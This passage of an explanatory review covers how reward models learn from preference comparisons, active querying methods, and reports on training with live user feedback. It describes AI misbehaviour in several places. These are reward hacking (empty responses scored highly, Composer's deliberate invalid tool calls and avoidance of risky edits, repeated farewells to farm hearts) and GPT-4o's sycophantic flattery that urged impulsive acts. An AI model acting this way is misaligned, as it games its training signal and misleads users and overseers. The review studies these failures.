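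This ability would matter in a medical emergency, where a response too blunt for most conversations may be the right one. But the test covers only style, and language models, not users, determined which response suits each prompt. Its safety questions sound alarming but are harmless, and it excludes standard refusals. The 24 models also learned from different data. Their low scores could come from narrow training data, from a standard of fit that differs from the test's, or from how they learn.

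### What a direct test would require

None of these studies combines a fixed number of labels, narrower traffic and measurements on rare high-stakes cases. Li and Khashabi come closest to holding the number of labels fixed, but they keep the prompts the same. Sun and colleagues change the prompts, but their synthetic prompts weren't designed to cover a broader range of situations.

Researchers could test the effect of prompt variety directly by drawing two equal-sized sets of prompts from a large conversation log, one in proportion to how often prompts arrive and the other spread more evenly across situations. The same policy would write the responses for both sets, and the same people would judge them. Training several reward models on each set would then show whether models that agree on common prompts disagree on rare ones. The researchers would also need to train policies against those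 reward models, because a scoring error does no harm if the policy still gives a good answer.

Researchers would have to search deliberately for the rare prompts. A study would need about 1,400 rare comparisons for each reward model to detect a drop in accuracy from 70% to 65% with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, though testing both models on the same comparisons could reduce that number. If a situation makes up 0.05% of conversations and each conversation provides one comparison, a random sample would need about 2.8 million conversations to supply 1,400.

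## Experiments that choose which comparisons to ask for

Active querying can do some of this searching by using a rule to pick the comparisons that should reveal the most. The baseline is random sampling, which picks comparisons regardless of how informative they are. Active querying could help even when traffic leaves part of the reward almost unmeasured, because the traffic may still contain a few comparisons that would measure that part.

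### Asking about the least certain difference

Das and colleagues follow their lower bound for randomly drawn prompts with an algorithm that chooses the prompts itself:

1. Fit the reward's weights to all the choices so far and compute the information matrix H.
2. For every prompt in the pool and every pair of responses to it, compute √(zᵀH⁻¹z), the standard error of the predicted reward difference.
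3. Ask a person about the pair with the largest standard error.
4. Add the answer to the data and start again.

At the start there are no data and H has no inverse, so the algorithm adds a small constant to each diagonal entry. When the labels run out, it averages the estimates from all the rounds and chooses the highest-scoring response for each prompt.

In the earlier example with two features, brevity and urgent medical advice, the standard error after 10,000 comparisons from traffic is 0.02 for a pair that differs only in brevity and 0.63 for a pair that differs only in the medical advice. The rule therefore selects the medical advice pair. Each answer adds 0.25 to the second entry of H, the same as an answer from traffic would, but only one traffic comparison in 1,000 is of this kind.

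| Targeted labels on medical advice | Further traffic needed for the same precision | Standard error of the weight | Choice probabilities compatible with the data (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 22% to 78% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.45 | 29% to 71% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.19 | 41% to 59% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 47% to 53% |

Ten targeted labels measure the rare feature as well as 10,000 more comparisons from traffic. The advantage is smaller for more common features. If half of all comparisons already measured the feature, targeting would only halve the number of labels needed. The calculation assumes the developer has suitable pairs to ask about.

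The same rule quickly finds the one unusual prompt among 10,000 in the example. All the difference vectors there have length 1, so the first pick is arbitrary. If that pick is an ordinary prompt, the unusual one becomes the most uncertain in the pool, and the rule picks it second. Random draws would take 10,000 comparisons on average to reach it.

Das and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for the worst prompt in the pool. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so four times as many labels roughly halve it. It covers rare prompts, unlike a bound on average regret, as long as they are in the pool and the reward is linear in the features. The bound is larger when one response can be strongly preferred to the other. If the largest possible reward difference is 5, it is about six times as large as it would be if both responses were always equally likely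 to be chosen.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses a related rule from experimental design called D-optimality, which chooses a whole batch of comparisons together to maximize the determinant of the information matrix. In the two-feature example, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries, about 6,244. When the earlier data are included, ten more comparisons on medical advice double the determinant, while ten more on brevity raise it by 0.1%. The paper also tests a simpler version that scores only the new batch. That version would split ten comparisons evenly between the two features because it leaves out the 9,990 already made on brevity.

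### Asking where several reward models disagree

The formula for the standard error assumes a linear reward with fixed features. A more flexible method trains several reward models on the same comparisons, then collects preferences on the pairs where they disagree. Asghari and colleagues do this by placing 100 small networks on top of one shared language model, which adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each small network includes a component with fixed random weights, so the networks start with different predictions. Training makes their predictions more similar on pairs that resemble the training data, but they tend to stay different on other pairs.

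The policy's sixteen responses to each prompt form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm selects for comparison the pair whose 100 predicted choice probabilities have the highest variance. The ordinary online version picks a pair at random.

An average prediction of 50% doesn't show whether the networks disagree. If every network predicts 50%, they agree that people are evenly split, and another answer would reveal little. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but one answer would count heavily against half the networks. A common measure of disagreement, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 bits when all the networks predict 50% and about 0.53 bits when they split evenly between 10% and 90%.

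*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model itself instead of a separate reward model. It calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the reward difference, compresses the resulting list of numbers, and uses it in place of z. Shorter texts tend to produce larger values, which would bias the method towards short responses, so it rescales every list to the same overall magnitude before comparing them.

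All these methods can miss a situation that the underlying model represents badly. If the model's features barely distinguish a message about an overdose from an ordinary question about tablets, the standard error for the overdose message will look small. Networks that share one language model can also give the same wrong answer.

### Avoiding a batch of near-copies

People label in batches because retraining a model after every answer would be slow. A rule that computes every score before the batch begins can therefore pick redundant prompts. If one prompt about medication has a very high score, ten similar prompts probably do too, and the rule picks all of them, even though the first few answers would have made the rest less useful.

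Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, saw this happen with BALD: only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second score to the disagreement between models. This score is high for a prompt that is unlike those already chosen and lies in a sparse region of the pool. BAL-PM updates it after every pick within a batch, without waiting for answers.

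Lin and colleagues get a similar effect by updating their version of the information matrix after every pick. Das and colleagues ran their experiments with a version of their algorithm that updates the matrix only at the end of each batch, so it protects less against near-copies.

Spreading labels over prompts would suit logs like WildChat, which has many templates. Prompts from one template mostly lie close together in the language model's feature space, so the rule would select only a few of them. But Melo and colleagues warn that it may also favour nonsensical prompts if the model scatters them widely in that space, and a public chatbot probably receives many such prompts.

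### Why near-ties suit the reward model and large gaps suit the policy

If the rule has to choose between a pair that people would find hard to rank and one with an obvious winner, the better choice depends on what the developer will do with the answer.

For estimating the reward, the close pair is usually better, because lopsided choices provide little information. But comparing two copies of the same response provides no information, even though they are perfectly tied. D-optimality avoids such comparisons because it also accounts for how much the features of the two responses differ.

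Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a different reason to ask about near-ties. They want to identify the better response in every pair in the pool, but don't need to know how much better it is. Suppose the estimated lead is 3 in one pair, with a margin of error of 2, and 0.2 in another, with a margin of 0.5. The rule that picks the largest uncertainty would choose the first pair, although its winner is already clear because the true lead is between 1 and 5. Zhao and Jun instead subtract the estimated lead from the margin of error, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, and ask about the second.

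The saving can be large. In one of their examples, d pairs each measure a separate feature. The better response leads by 1 in every pair except one, where it leads by a small amount ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is d/ε² labels for the largest-uncertainty rule and d + 1/ε² for the new rule. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the bounds are 10,000 and 200 labels. But the new rule gives low priority to a pair once its winner is clear, even if the size of the lead is still very uncertain. That size matters when a reward model has to weigh urgent medical advice against a friendly tone.

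Fine-tuning is different because methods such as DPO train directly on each comparison, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. If the better response leads by only 0.2, people choose it about 55% of the time, so of 100 labels, 55 push the policy the right way and 45 the wrong way, for a net push of 10. With a lead of 3, the split is about 95 to 5 and the net push is 90. Close pairs are common, since Melo and colleagues report that labellers typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time.

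A developer can avoid the conflict by using different pairs for the two purposes. Asghari and colleagues, for example, train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as well as on the pair they asked about. This works only if the reward model is accurate enough to identify the best and worst responses.

### How nine rules compared on the same prompts

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested both uses of the data. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight models wrote responses, a rule picked two of them, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers then used each rule's data to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows five of the nine rules. The first column of gains is averaged over four benchmarks (maths, instruction following, truthfulness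 and general quality), on which the starting model averaged 0.506. The second column is for a reward-model benchmark, on which the starting model scored 0.290.

| How the rule picks two responses | Gain after fine-tuning | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Largest uncertainty about the winner | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Always a small and a large model from the Qwen family | 0.137 | 0.100 |
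| Best and worst under two randomly drawn reward estimates | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest gap that the uncertainty allows | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the fine-tuning column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise. Choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone was clearly worse than choosing them at random for fine-tuning and about as good for reward models, which fits the argument about noisy labels.

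The reward-model results fit the argument less well, because the rule that seeks the largest possible gap also produced the best reward model of the five. However, that rule also favours responses about which little is known, because it uses the most optimistic estimate for one response and the most pessimistic for the other. The two Qwen models provide a reliable gap but little variety, and the reward model trained on their responses was by far the worst.

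The saving in labels also depended on what they were used for. With the two rules that seek large gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 randomly picked ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset, a saving of only a third. More than half of the best-and-worst rule's fine-tuning advantage over random picking came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval. When the researchers replaced DPO with two other fine-tuning methods, random picking did much better, but only with a lot of data.

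A rule that selects pairs with a large gap in quality would also be awkward in a live product, because it would show users a poor response alongside a good one. A user asking about an overdose might act on the poor response, whereas a paid annotator can read it safely.

### The tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, their algorithm matched the win rate of an offline method that used 200,000. They measured win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. They say earlier studies of active exploration reported savings of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

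The choice of pairs explains only part of the tenfold gain over the offline method. Online training with randomly picked pairs already did much better than that method, and choosing pairs by disagreement added a further improvement.

The paper's thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results, and extending both curves suggested that one million choices would match a billion offline ones. A billion is 5,000 times the largest number of choices in the experiment, so a small error in the shape of the offline curve could greatly change the projected gain.

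The prompts were also unusually favourable, since they covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and more without repeats. The test prompts came from the same repository. The experiment therefore shows how much labelling a developer can save by choosing responses well when the prompts are already varied. With few kinds of prompt, there might be less to learn from each pair, or wasted labels might be more common, which would increase the saving.

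### Choosing prompts from a pool

Das and colleagues let their rule choose the prompt as well as the responses. In their first experiment, GPT-2, a small early language model, continued film reviews, and an automatic classifier labeled the more positive continuation as preferred. A reward model trained on 250 comparisons that the rule chose from the 5,000 available was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 chosen at random. They then trained one policy with a reward model built from 500 comparisons the rule chose, and another with the best reward model built from random ones. The first policy beat the second 60% of the time.

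This is a large saving, but on a very simple task. Positive sentiment alone determines every choice, so a rule only needs to find a few comparisons that reveal it, whereas real preferences involve many qualities at once.

In the second experiment, Gemma-2B answered single-turn prompts from Anthropic's dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. With 2,000 labels each, the policy trained on chosen comparisons again beat the policy trained on random ones 60% of the time. But the researchers had built the training set to make random sampling do badly. They used a separate reward model to sort the comparisons by how clear the winner was, then raised the share of near-ties from 43% to 56%. They acknowledge that random sampling is more likely to hurt performance in such a setting. Everyday traffic may contain just as many uninformative comparisons, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

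Melo and colleagues used real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, which an earlier project had collected. The pool held 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so it repeated many prompts. BALD did no better than random sampling on new Reddit posts. BAL-PM reached the same accuracy in predicting people's choices (measured by log-likelihood) with 33% fewer labels. The saving stayed between 31% and 33% when the researchers replaced the underlying seven-billion-parameter language model with 70-billion and 140-billion-parameter models.

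They also tested the same reward models on summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool. On these summaries, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels than random sampling, and even BALD had some advantage. The result is encouraging, and this trial comes closest of any here to testing whether a better choice of comparisons prepares a reward model for unfamiliar situations. But the task was still summarization, and summarizing news is very different from responding to a medical emergency. The researchers did not train a policy, so the trial doesn't show whether the better predictions would have changed an assistant's behaviour.

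Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label, using the Anthropic data. They tested three language models with two to eight billion parameters, and a reward model supplied the labels in place of people. In each round they drew 500 random prompts with ten responses each and used each rule to select from the 22,500 possible pairs. The two versions of D-optimality ranked responses to new prompts most accurately for a given number of labels, and their results varied less from run to run. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked even better.

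They also tried comparisons between responses to different prompts, such as whether one answer suits its question better than another answer suits a different question. This usually made labels more informative for every rule. Comparing across prompts widens the range of difference vectors because features of the prompt no longer cancel out. Such comparisons would suit paid annotators better than users, who see only their own conversations.

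### When random sampling did as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent advantage for active querying. They trained four models with up to seven billion parameters using online DPO. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples in each setting. The judges were reward models and language models of very different quality.

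The active rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable. From these it picks the pairs with the largest gap in a reward computed from the policy itself. Random sampling drew pairs from the same candidates under the same labelling budget. It had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. The table shows five of these combinations, averaged over three runs. The last two columns give the change in accuracy on seven general benchmarks, in percentage points.

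| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
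| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The active rule helped most clearly where training tended to collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with either of two weaker judges, some runs with random sampling lost much of their general ability, while the runs with active sampling kept theirs. One collapsing model's responses got shorter until, by step 500, all of them were empty. Its win rate still rose above 70%, because the reward model judging it gave empty responses higher scores. This is reward hacking, and it means that a high win rate in the table may not indicate a better assistant.

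Even this benefit was unreliable. On UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa judge, the active version of Llama collapsed in some runs. With the Skywork judge, both sampling methods led to large average losses of ability for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B.

Active querying was also slow. Each cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the policy took about 181 seconds, 20 times as long as the nine seconds for random sampling. In most settings, the active rule didn't reduce the number of labels needed. Three minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it saved hours of expert labelling.

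These results contradict the positive ones less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues compare two ways of sampling within online training, whereas Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold gain against an offline method. Random pairs from a policy that keeps changing already supply some variety. Oh and colleagues also drew their candidates from one small model at a time, while Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models of very different ability, which made large gaps in quality easier to find.

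The rules also differ in what they measure. A policy's responses to a request for a poem can be unpredictable because many poems would be good answers, even if the reward for poems is already well known. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested keeps no record of which directions earlier comparisons have measured, so in the two-feature example nothing would make it select comparisons about medical advice in particular. The trial is good evidence against that rule as a default for small models, but it doesn't test the inverse information matrix, an ensemble or a rule that spreads labels over prompts. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that other rules and much larger models might give different results.

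None of the trials, positive or negative, reports performance on rare, high-stakes prompts. They report average win rates, benchmark scores or accuracy on held-out comparisons, which rare mistakes barely affect. A tenfold saving measured this way could come entirely from common prompts.

### Situations that the pool lacks

The trials give their rules different amounts of freedom:

| Trial | What the rule chooses | Where the prompts come from |
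|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Two of 16 responses to each prompt | An internal repository of varied prompts |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Two of 30 responses to each prompt | Public collections |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts from a random batch, then pairs of responses | Public collections |
| Shen, Sun and Ton | Pairs of responses from 500 random prompts | A public collection |
| Das and colleagues | Prompts with their pairs of responses | A fixed pool |
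| Melo and colleagues | Prompts with their pairs of responses | A fixed pool of about 14,000 prompts |
| Lin and colleagues | Prompts with newly generated pairs of responses | A fixed pool |

A rule can direct labels towards a rare situation only if it chooses prompts, not just responses, and the traffic contains that situation. In the earlier example, 5,000 of the product's 10 million logged conversations (0.05%) involve a particular high-stakes situation. A random sample of 10,000 conversations for labelling would include about five of them. A perfect rule could include all 5,000, but it would have to search the whole log. If it sees only 500 random prompts per round, as in the trial by Shen, Sun and Ton, only about 22% of rounds will include any prompts from this situation.

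A smaller log limits how much careful selection can help. A product with 10,000 conversations would have about five that involve the situation. The developer could generate ten responses to each and have annotators judge all 225 possible pairs. Those judgments would be a good measure of how people want the assistant to answer those five users. If all five were in danger themselves, the judgments would reveal less about how to answer someone who is worried about a friend. The trial of BAL-PM met a similar limit. The method found new prompts much faster than random sampling did, until it had nearly used up the 14,000 in the pool.

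If the situation never arises, someone has to write or collect new prompts. None of these trials tests a rule for generating new prompts. Melikidze and colleagues suggest extending their method to select prompts, but selecting an existing prompt is easier than inventing a useful one.

A language model could write prompts on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and annotators could compare the responses. But reward models can disagree most about prompts that nobody would ever send. The prompts would need to be checked for realism, and a check based on resemblance to past traffic would tend to reject the situations that the traffic lacks. Annotators would also have to imagine the user's circumstances. If the prompt is about an overdose, a doctor's judgement of the two responses may be better evidence than a choice by the person in danger, but if it is about grief or a family conflict,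 an outsider may not know which reply would have helped.

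## Reports from systems trained on live user feedback

Few companies that train on live traffic publish much about how they do it. The most detailed public account is CharacterFlywheel, in which Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chatbots. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create characters, and the model plays them. Seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and Meta deployed the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025.

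### How Meta thins out its traffic

The product generates far more conversations than Meta can train on, so a three-step procedure picks a sample:

1. Filters remove conversations that fail safety or privacy checks.
2. A language model represents each remaining prompt as a list of numbers, and the procedure prunes prompts that lie close together.
3. A last round of sampling adjusts the mix. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it is, and at least 10% must be opening turns. Sampling can also match features such as language, users' goals and conversation length to the original traffic or to a chosen target.

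Pruning should raise the share of unusual prompts because it mostly removes common ones. The third step can undo some of this increase when its target is the original traffic.

Annotators then compare responses, and Meta retrains the reward model as new batches arrive. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on each batch from late 2024.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
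|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model predicted October's choices only a little better than guessing. If the traffic had merely repeated itself, the model should have predicted them almost as well as September's. Live traffic apparently kept supplying comparisons that the older data didn't cover. The prompts may not fully explain this, since the policy and the product also changed between batches.

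Fresh prompts also helped the policy. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions, then tested both on users. The copy trained on fresh prompts had 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how regularly the average user engaged during the test week) and 10.6% higher depth (how much users engaged, among those who engaged at all).

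When the team picked the prompts with the lowest average reward scores, role-play and romance came up four times as often as they should have, because long conversations get low scores regardless of difficulty. The team now picks the prompts whose responses vary most in score.

### Why version 12 failed

Before a release, the team measures how often the reward model scores the new version's response above the old one's. On user traffic, successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a seven-day test with randomly assigned users, version 12 raised breadth by 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised them by 4.47% and 18.2%.

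Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted to the user traffic on which they trained the reward model. If so, more varied comparisons might have prevented the failure. Another possible explanation is that Meta optimised too hard, which can lead to reward hacking even on familiar prompts. Nie and colleagues also blame aggressive optimisation, and the remedy they describe is mainly to limit it. Meta now keeps the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%, and treats a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning.

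The gap between 70.7% and 43.7% favours overfitting as the explanation, because a trick that worked on all prompts would have raised both figures. The paper's text presents these figures as win rates on two kinds of prompts, but a chart caption attributes them to two reward models, each trained on one kind of traffic. If the caption is right, the gap shows that the two reward models scored the responses differently, which can also happen in ordinary reward hacking.

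The live test results are harder to explain by overfitting alone. The participants were ordinary users, so a policy overfitted to user traffic should still have done well with them if the reward model scored their conversations correctly, which it probably didn't. Annotators' preferences may also have been a poor guide to engagement, whichever prompts the annotators saw.

One release is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations, and the recovery in versions 13 to 15 adds little. Meta lowered the win rates, but it also changed the annotation guidelines and the data mix to reduce emoji, which had become much more common in versions 11 and 12. A proper test would start from one checkpoint and vary the breadth of the comparisons and the amount of optimisation separately.

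### What thumbs-up and hearts measure

Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions. Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these models unsuitable as direct rewards:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common.
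- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the use.
- The model relies too much on how satisfied the user sounded earlier and too little on the latest response.

The first bias could be dangerous when, for example, someone may have taken an overdose and the best reply might be to ask what they took and when. The last two are less harmful than they look if the model only ranks responses to the same prompt, because every response then has the same use and earlier messages. But they still allow a model to predict reactions well while being a poor measure of quality.

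Meta predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but ended up using these predictions only to help select responses for supervised training. Han and colleagues, working on Meta's general assistant, went further and added predicted heart reactions to the reward. They tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts, with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell further at the higher weight, and safety scores fell by similar amounts at both. With too much optimisation, the model began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

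The heart predictor also penalised some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering out the examples behind this bias barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

User traffic can bias a policy even when the reward doesn't. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, yet the policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, some of which an earlier version of the model had written.

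### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives user ratings a smaller role. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings probably amplified the shift because users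 sometimes favour agreeable answers. The account gives no result for the same update without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small live test liked it. Its safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a launch concentrated on harm by malicious users.

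OpenAI adds that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Tests designed around the older traffic would have given these conversations too little weight.

### Narrow traffic or a flawed signal

The evidence on GPT-4o suggests that the problem was mostly a flawed feedback signal. ChatGPT's traffic was broad, and the people who tried the sycophantic model approved of it, so collecting more ratings from the same people would have measured the wrong preference more precisely.

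But the strength of that preference depends on the situation and on who judges. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues measured it in three collections of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). An automated grader scored how strongly each response validated what the user had said. The figures below give the probability that people preferred the more validating response minus the probability that they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

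| Collection | All claims | Low stakes | High stakes | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +12.5 | +2.9 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +7.8 | +16.3 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena is the collection most like live feedback, because its voters are users judging answers to their own prompts. Paid crowdworkers supplied the Anthropic data, and annotators in five countries supplied Community Alignment, which researchers designed to capture diverse values. The preference for validation at high stakes and on false moral claims was strongest in Chatbot Arena. However, the two responses there usually come from different models, so the more validating one may also have been better in other ways.

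Narrow traffic can still make a flawed signal worse. When a user's claim is correct, agreeing with the user and being accurate require much the same response, so comparisons on correct claims can't separate a reward for agreement from a reward for accuracy. The robot's data similarly couldn't separate closeness to the mouth from movement towards the back of the head. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that data full of valid claims may reward validation for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

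Comparisons on false claims would distinguish the two rewards, but if Chatbot Arena's voters made them, many would favour the wrong reward. A developer would therefore need different judges as well as different prompts.

### Coding assistants and search

Products for programmers have a narrower purpose, and their users can often check the result. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit as someone types and handles over 400 million requests a day. As a simplified version of its reward, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

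0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent when p is below 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the main gain was fewer bad ones. But a model gets feedback only when it makes a suggestion. If it wrongly predicts rejection in some unusual kind of code, it will stop making suggestions there and get no evidence of the error unless randomness occasionally produces a suggestion.

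Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, on user reactions. In live tests, this made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to survive in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Training originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid ones on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. In both cases, Composer's own behavior removed difficult situations from the feedback it was trained on.

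Cursor corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests. That seems right for common behaviour, since Composer's rate of editing fell sharply enough to show up in routine monitoring. But a hack confined to one conversation in 10,000 would hardly change the rates being monitored.

Tencent's code-completion tool learns from the code that programmers end up keeping. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Echo* that its acceptance rate among the company's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among external users, the rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, with gains in every programming language they list. The main training set had only 50,000 examples, selected from the work of about 10,000 daily users. Feedback from one company's programmers was therefore varied enough to help others,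 at least on ordinary code.

An acceptance rate is a poor measure of rare, serious mistakes, since a programmer may accept code with a security flaw they haven't noticed. GitHub tests new models for Copilot's edit suggestions offline and with its own and Microsoft's engineers before trying them on a small share of live requests. In the live stage, it tracks acceptance, hidden suggestions and speed, none of which would quickly reveal such a flaw.

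*SERM* (2026), one of the few papers to report a result on unusual requests, describes a search model that learns from live queries to judge how relevant results are. In a live test, the rate at which users changed their query fell by 0.08% overall and by 0.13% for uncommon queries, both tiny but statistically significant changes. Training on traffic evidently doesn't have to neglect uncommon requests, although uncommon searches are usually harmless.

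### A small model that improves and then decays

Few reports on live products cover what happens when the same model keeps learning for months. Kongsilp (2026) tested this with simulated users in *Learning through Discernment*. Each simulated day, a 0.6-billion-parameter model tried 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated shopper reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts had succeeded, and the model trained on those overnight.

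When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts using the shopper's words, its average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and fell to 5 by the end of the year.

Kongsilp then built separate models to read the shoppers' reactions. One of them mistook polite farewells such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night, having learned from one to three failed attempts mislabeled this way. A stricter version kept four of five runs at 53 to 60 for two weeks. Those four then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60 because they had too few attempts to learn from, although most of those attempts were still genuine successes.

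Both a flawed signal and a shortage of good examples did damage. The signal mattered more over two weeks. Across 97 runs, the share of failures among the training examples correlated at −0.81 with the final score. In a second benchmark, where simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their request, 80% of the examples the stricter version accepted were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for.

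Large products may be more robust than the system in these runs. Its model was tiny, its training replayed only the 150 most recent examples, and most of what the model learned or forgot in the shop was to complete a purchase.

Real users' written complaints can also be informative. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and asked models to improve the responses, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. An automated judge often missed the improvement. When only the response informed by the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred that response 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. However, the measure of whether a problem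 was fixed was also automated, and it agreed only weakly with human checks on the real conversations.

### What developers add for rare dangerous cases

Developers don't rely on traffic alone for dangerous situations. Meta's general assistant has a safety reward built on adversarial prompts. For the social chatbots, Nie and colleagues mix internal safety examples into supervised training and into a short round of preference training that they use to fix urgent problems. Each new version must also pass a red-team review, in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour, before Meta deploys it.

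Most of this material prepares a model for users who want to do harm. The GPT-4o update mainly endangered users who were upset, impulsive or too trusting, and prompts written to extract dangerous instructions would not have revealed that risk.

Written rules can cover situations that no user has raised. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. The rule didn't prevent the failure, because no launch test checked whether the new model followed it.

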